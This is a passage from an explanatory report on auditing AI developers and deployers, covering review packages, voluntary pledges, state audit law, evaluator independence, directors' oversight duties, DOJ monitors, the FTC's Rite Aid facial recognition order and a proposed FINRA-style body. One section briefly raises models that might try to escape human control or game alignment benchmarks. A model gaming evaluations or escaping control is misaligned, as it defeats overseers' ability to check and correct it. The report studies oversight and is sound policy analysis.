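Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence by how directly it reflects what a company does. Organisation charts and published policies show how the company means to govern itself. Internal reports show how it turns those intentions into procedures, and interviews with staff show whether anyone follows them. Monitoring systems and computer code provide technical evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description. A reviewer can compare this evidence with the framework as written, or first translate the framework into a list of specific controls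 and check each one. For example, "we restrict access to our most capable models" might become a list of authorised people, a monthly check of that list and a log of every use. A third method is to rate how mature each process is.

They then combine the options into packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm with experts in each subject |
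| Evidence | Charts and policies | Also internal procedures and interviews | All four kinds, including technical evidence |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The minimalist review would give the public almost no assurance, because the reviewer reads the rules, sees little of the work and publishes no result. Its main use would be to get a company used to outsiders. Under the other two packages, the company would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas.

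The pairing of accountants with AI evaluators follows from a comparison of possible reviewers by Homewood and colleagues, who rate the Big Four high on risk management and compliance reviews but low on knowledge of advanced AI. They rate evaluators such as METR high on knowledge of AI but low on compliance reviews, because as of 2025 these evaluators had never done one. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and at least one of the researchers worked for METR. Joint reviews cost more to arrange, and each reviewer may assume that the other is responsible for a fault.

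Vague promises also make companies harder to audit. Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No reviewer could find that the company had broken this promise, because it complies whether it asks anyone or not. Homewood and colleagues would have the framework specify when consultation is required. They would also have reviewers list every promise that was too vague to test. This second remedy seems more practical because the company doesn't have to rewrite its framework first.

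They also take the risk of leaks seriously. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. METR reported two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can limit the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens or by keeping the most sensitive ones in a reading room. These precautions are better than withholding the files, which would limit what the reviewer can conclude.

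### What companies have promised and what the law requires

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

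These pledges remain voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditor must finish or report. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Signatories of the accord can withdraw from it, but Illinois will require audits by law. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

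Federal rules were still proposals in autumn 2026. A broad AI safety bill was already before Congress when Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the existing bill. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028, the audits it requires might never take place.

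### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

The commitments that the White House published don't define an auditor, so the role could go to an accounting firm that has never examined a language model, or to a consultancy that hopes to sell the company other services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly addresses this with the company's own criteria. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and who neither own its shares nor depend on it financially or operationally. It has given a team from METR access much like an employee's, and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them, and another signatory to the commitments could adopt weaker ones.

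Evaluators can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR took no fee from Anthropic, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, so it hardly needs one company's business. But Anthropic could refuse any of its requests for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and its contacts inside the company may say less after the dismissals at OpenAI.

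So far METR's published work doesn't suggest that it has held back to keep its access. In May it called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in August it received more access than it had expected. But this is only one evaluator and one company, at a time when Anthropic was publicly calling for outside scrutiny, and it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release. Readers also can't tell what an evaluator decided not to ask for. A legal right to evidence, like the Netherlands Court of Audit's, would be a firmer basis for access than a company's goodwill.

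Cotra raises the deeper problem that the science may not be ready for audits. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and the companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish their findings before anyone tries to certify safety.

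This is a good objection to an auditor who declares a model safe. It has less force against a compliance review, because a reviewer can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether it released the model anyway, all without a theory of how models come to deceive people. The two kinds of work can proceed together, provided the auditor's report doesn't present compliance as safety.

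The speed of progress is harder to deal with. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made about 22 weeks' worth of progress, at its old pace, during METR's 11 weeks there. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about two years' worth. METR published a week after its access ended, which is very fast for an audit, but its figure was still for October. Evaluators who stay in the company, as METR's team now does, can follow changes as they happen. They may also grow friendlier with the people they assess, so someone else would need to check their work periodically.

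### What an ordinary deployer could borrow

METR's question applies to almost any organisation that uses AI. Managers at the invented insurer might survey the reviewers, learn that they all finish files much faster with the claims system, and report a success. An auditor would compare wrongful refusals, complaints and payment times before and after the insurer introduced the system, and check what else had changed, such as staff numbers or the mix of claims. The insurer's results are easier to check than Anthropic's because an assessor can reopen a refused claim and decide whether the policy covered it, whereas nobody can establish how long a month of research would have taken without AI.

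The auditor could also compare the insurer's private and public statements. If the claims department tells the board that reviewers "sometimes" approve recommendations unread, while the insurer promises on its website that a person reviews each decision, the auditor has found a problem before testing any claims. The insurer may want to keep some evidence, such as its fraud detection rules, out of the published report. The auditor could accept that on METR's terms, by stating that evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

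A compliance review checks a company against its own commitments, and most deployers have no safety framework that sets these out. A reviewer could check an insurer against its AI policy instead, once someone had turned the policy's general statements into controls, but no accord or Illinois audit requirement obliges the insurer to have that policy reviewed. Some parts of a developer's framework would not apply to an insurer, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, which the model's developer is responsible for.

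METR's approach is the hardest part to transfer. Its assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks at one company. The same effort at 1,000 insurers would require about 600 people working for a year, and donors who pay to study catastrophic risks are unlikely to fund it. Insurers would need shorter audits with standard questions, and probably another source of funding. An ordinary insurer also has less reason to invite an outsider in, since few people watch how it uses AI and it has no public promise to keep.

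## What can be done with an organisation that fails its audit?

When a model does badly in a test, its developer can retrain it, add a filter, restrict who may use it or withdraw it, all without the model's consent. A firm that fails an audit is harder to change because it has a legal right to dispute the findings, its owners want a return and its employees have contracts. No one can adjust a firm step by step as training adjusts a network, so someone has to work out which rule, target or person to change, and then persuade or force the firm to make the change.

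At the invented insurer, a manager would need only a minute to delete the instruction to refuse claims without a receipt. Reopening the 12,000 claims it affected, at fifteen minutes each, would take 3,000 hours, or between nine and ten working days for forty reviewers who did nothing else. The quota is more expensive to fix. A reviewer who reads every file can finish 32 in an eight-hour day instead of 120, so the insurer would need almost four times as many reviewers or a cheaper way to catch errors. It would also have to pay the estimated 3,600 claims it wrongly refused. The same managers who made the savings would have to approve this spending.

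### The directors' duty of oversight

The board of directors can overrule those managers. The committee of independent directors that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires can also check whether managers act on an auditor's findings. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then knowingly fail to monitor it.

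An important test of this duty came after the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products in 2015 because of an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in which three people died. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf. Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019), summarises the allegations in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, and managers knew of the growing problem, but the board's minutes didn't mention it. The board's only recorded discussion of food safety before the recall was in September 2014, when a manager reported that a recent outside audit "went well".

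The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this showed only what managers did. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers must pass on bad results, although the company's survival depended on its ice cream being safe. The court let the claim proceed. It didn't find the directors liable, because at that stage it had to assume that the shareholder's factual allegations were true.

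The court also considered who could fairly decide whether to sue the managers. A board normally makes that decision, so the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the lower court had found reason to doubt only seven. The eighth, W.J. Rankin, had risen from administrative assistant to finance chief under the family that ran the company. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The Supreme Court thought these ties were enough to doubt his impartiality. A board that receives a bad audit can also be too close to the managers to judge them fairly, for example if most of the insurer's directors owe their positions to the chief executive who approved the quota.

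The duty is narrow, because the court asks whether directors made a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, not whether the system worked well. Strine cites similar claims that were dismissed against the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and the directors of General Motors, whose customers had died. Both boards had reporting systems. According to Delaware Lawyer (2020), most oversight suits over large data breaches were also dismissed or settled out of court.

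The insurer's directors would therefore probably avoid liability if a risk committee received a quarterly report on the claims system, even if the report gave the number of files closed but left out the wrongful refusals. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) advises boards to design their reporting around their company's main risks, which for an insurer would include refusing valid claims. Once the directors receive an audit report that documents the failure, it becomes harder for them to defend doing nothing. But because the shareholder sues on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company and not to the people whose claims were wrongly refused.

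### What prosecutors ask

When US federal prosecutors investigate a company for a possible crime, they examine its compliance programme, the arrangements it has for preventing and detecting wrongdoing. Their assessment can affect whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and what the company must do afterwards. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. An auditor who tests a control's design and operation examines much of the same material. The question about resources applies directly to the insurer's hurried reviewers.

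Several questions concern AI and apply even to companies that use it without developing it. Prosecutors may ask whether controls limit the AI to its intended purposes, how the company trains its staff to use it, and what baseline of human decision-making the company judges it against. They may also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The insurer's bad instruction was in effect from May to December, and an outside auditor, rather than the insurer, discovered what it had done.

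The guidance also gives companies a reason to act on audits. Prosecutors ask which audits would have found the misconduct, whether those audits took place, and how managers and the board followed up. The guidance treats uncovering misconduct in time for the company to repair and report it as a strong sign that a programme works. This partly counters the incentive for a cautious legal department, which might otherwise conclude that it is safer not to commission an audit at all. The guidance applies only if there may have been a crime. An insurer that carelessly refuses valid claims may be breaking its contracts without committing a crime, so it might never have to answer prosecutors' questions.

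### Monitors

When a company settles a case, the authorities may require it to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks whether it carries out the promised reforms. The monitor often stays for several years. Volkswagen had to accept one after pleading guilty. A monitor can check whether a firm's correction worked and whether it lasts, roughly as repeated testing does for a retrained model.

American policy on monitors has changed with the administration. Guidance from 2018 encouraged prosecutors to use monitors only where there was a demonstrable need, and the Biden administration dropped the suggestion that they should be exceptional (Morgan Lewis, *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy*, 2025). In May 2025 the Department of Justice restricted their use again. Prosecutors must now consider, among other things, whether another public body already oversees the company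 and whether the company can test its own controls. Monitors must cap their hourly rates and submit a budget for the whole job (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The Department of Justice also ordered a review of existing agreements with companies to see whether any should end early, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025). Some monitorships did end early (Compliance Week, *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in*, 2025). In December 2025 the deputy attorney general listed the overuse of monitors among the problems that a new policy should solve, Mayer Brown (2026) reports. Under that policy, issued in March 2026, prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). If the company also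 repairs the damage, the department will normally decline to prosecute it.

This gives a firm more reason to come forward when an audit uncovers a crime, but there may be no outsider to check whether the repair lasted. That matters less for a firm with strong internal auditors than for one like the insurer, where nobody compared the complaints team's results with the model's instructions.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

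In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an AI system that the company had bought from outside suppliers. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the account below is the FTC's.

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, according to the FTC. The FTC's (2023) court complaint describes how the system worked. Staff built a database with photographs of at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras compared shoppers with the photographs, and when the software found a likely match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally didn't include the software's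 confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

Rite Aid had sensible rules for some of this, but the FTC alleged that staff often didn't follow them.

| Rite Aid's rule | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Use clear, evenly lit photographs | Staff regularly added blurry or badly lit ones |
| Give authorised users one to two hours of training | Rite Aid almost never checked that they had received it |
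| Call out the suspect's name before asking them to leave | Most database entries had no name |
| Record the outcome of every alert | Staff recorded nothing for about two-thirds of alerts |
| Only observe or serve certain people | Staff asked them to leave more often than they observed them |

The programme also had design faults. Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy or asked its first supplier for test results, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. It then changed suppliers and again obtained no evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

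Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, the software matched a Black woman with a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

### What a test of the software would have missed

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. That would look excellent in a test. But if a store compares each visitor with 20,000 photographs, about 2 per cent of innocent visitors will trigger a false alert. In a store with 1,000 visitors a day, that is 20 false alerts a day. With only 100 photographs of local suspects, the same software would produce one every ten days. Rite Aid controlled the size of the database, and it trained security staff to "push for as many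 enrollments as possible".

An auditor could have found the problem in the alert log without testing the software. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts placed the same person in distant locations within an impossibly or implausibly short time. One photograph led to over 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 stores. Another, which staff in the Bronx had added, produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles.

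Testing the model would still have been worthwhile, because many facial recognition systems make more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and more for women than for men. Rite Aid never checked whether its system did. But a test of the model couldn't have revealed where Rite Aid chose to use it. About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would have exposed people in those areas to more false alerts.

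### What the order imposed

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed that February, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms derived from them.

The rest of the order is about the organisation. Rite Aid must test any other system that monitors customers' bodies or behaviour for security, both before using it and every year afterwards. The tests must take place in conditions like those in its stores and take account of what employees do. Rite Aid must train those employees every year, including on automation bias, and record whether each alert was right and what staff did about it. Every month it must remove photographs linked to two or more errors. It must notify customers when staff act against them because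 of an alert, with exceptions for safety, and investigate their complaints. The board receives a written assessment every year. If Rite Aid lacks sound evidence that a system is accurate, or can't remove a serious risk to customers, it must stop using the system.

Much of this would suit the insurer, whose reviewers would have to take part in the test under their normal quota.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid didn't include a fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a call for other companies to treat the order as "a baseline", but the order binds only Rite Aid and those acting with it.

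### Who can make a firm change?

A regulator isn't the only body that can put pressure on a firm like the insurer.

| Who | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand records and order changes | Needs staff, and has to learn of the problem |
| Court | Award compensation or issue orders | Someone has to know they were wronged and sue |
| Company that insures the firm against lawsuits | Raise its price or refuse cover | Has little reason to act on harms that never lead to a lawsuit |
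| Customers | Leave, or demand better terms | Can't see how the firm makes decisions |
| AI supplier | Cut off access | Loses income, and can't see what staff do |
| Self-regulatory body | Examine members and penalise them | The 2026 proposals focus on AI developers |

Regulators have the broadest powers to act against an organisation that fails its audit, but those powers achieve little if regulators don't use them, as New York's weak enforcement of Local Law 144 shows.

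An AI supplier can act fastest because it can switch off an organisation's access in minutes. This response works better against a firm that uses a model for fraud than against one that uses it carelessly. If the supplier cut off the insurer, people with genuine claims would wait longer, and the insurer could buy another model and keep the quota. The organisation's own customers have more influence when they are large. An employer that buys health cover for 10,000 people could ask to see the audit before it renews the contract, whereas a single policyholder who asked would probably get no answer.

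### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to belong to it, the industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI developers. By July 2026, Google had published its own proposal, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for such a body, and Bloomberg had reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan that the White House was reviewing.

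In Thomas's version, the body's staff would audit how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. If a member contested a finding, the two sides would first seek a settlement to repair the fault. A formal decision would come only if that failed, and it could be appealed to the body's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would reserve its resources for suspensions and large fines. Smaller penalties are useful because regulators hesitate to use drastic ones, as Gujarat's regulator hesitated to do with moderate polluters.

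An industry body might go easy on its own members, so Thomas would give it a board with an independent majority, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals examined. Insurers might want this too, because one that pays valid claims may lose customers to a cheaper rival that refuses them. But if every insurer saves money by hurrying its reviewers, they may all prefer a lenient examiner.

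Members would be developers whose models took at least 10^26 operations to train. A firm that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have to choose it from a register of cleared models and confirm that the firm hadn't weakened its safeguards. Neither requirement would affect the insurer's quota. FINRA itself is a closer precedent for deployers than Thomas's plan, since many brokers deal directly with the public. State regulators already supervise insurers, so a new body would be more useful in fields without a specialised supervisor, such as recruitment.

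### Do these remedies change conduct?

Rite Aid's history suggests that regular assessments don't guarantee compliance. The company had been under an FTC order on data security since 2010, with an independent assessment every two years, and the FTC alleged in 2023 that it had broken that order by failing to vet its suppliers properly. Facebook's assessments after 2012 were also disappointing. Two companies can't show that such orders usually fail, since nobody knows how they would have behaved without one. The new Rite Aid order also gives little evidence that such orders work. By the FTC's account, the company had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before the order, and it was in bankruptcy when it settled.

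Legal outcomes are also poor evidence of whether the duty of oversight works, because courts decide whether directors tried to stay informed, not whether the company then behaved better. After *Marchand*, a board could protect itself by creating a committee and keeping careful minutes, which might bring bad news to the directors sooner or might only improve the company's records.

The effect of monitors is hard to isolate because prosecutors tend to impose them on companies with weak controls, which might break the law again more often than others even if monitors help. A monitorship may end early because the company has reformed or because the prosecutors' priorities have changed. A fairer comparison would follow companies with similar offences and controls, some of which had no monitor only because they settled after the policy changed. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that outside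 checks can change conduct, but it tested a package of new rules for routine audits, not a monitor sent in after a scandal.

For a single firm, the auditor can at least repeat the original measurement. Six months after the insurer promised to reform, the auditor could draw 200 newly refused claims at random and have assessors decide them again. If they found no wrongful refusals, the true rate would probably be below 1.5 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent that the first audit found among claims refused for a missing receipt. If the insurer still refuses claims for that reason, the auditor should sample them separately. The auditor should also check how long reviewers now spend on each file. Without these checks, the insurer could get a good result by withdrawing one bad instruction while its reviewers kept approving recommendations without reading them.
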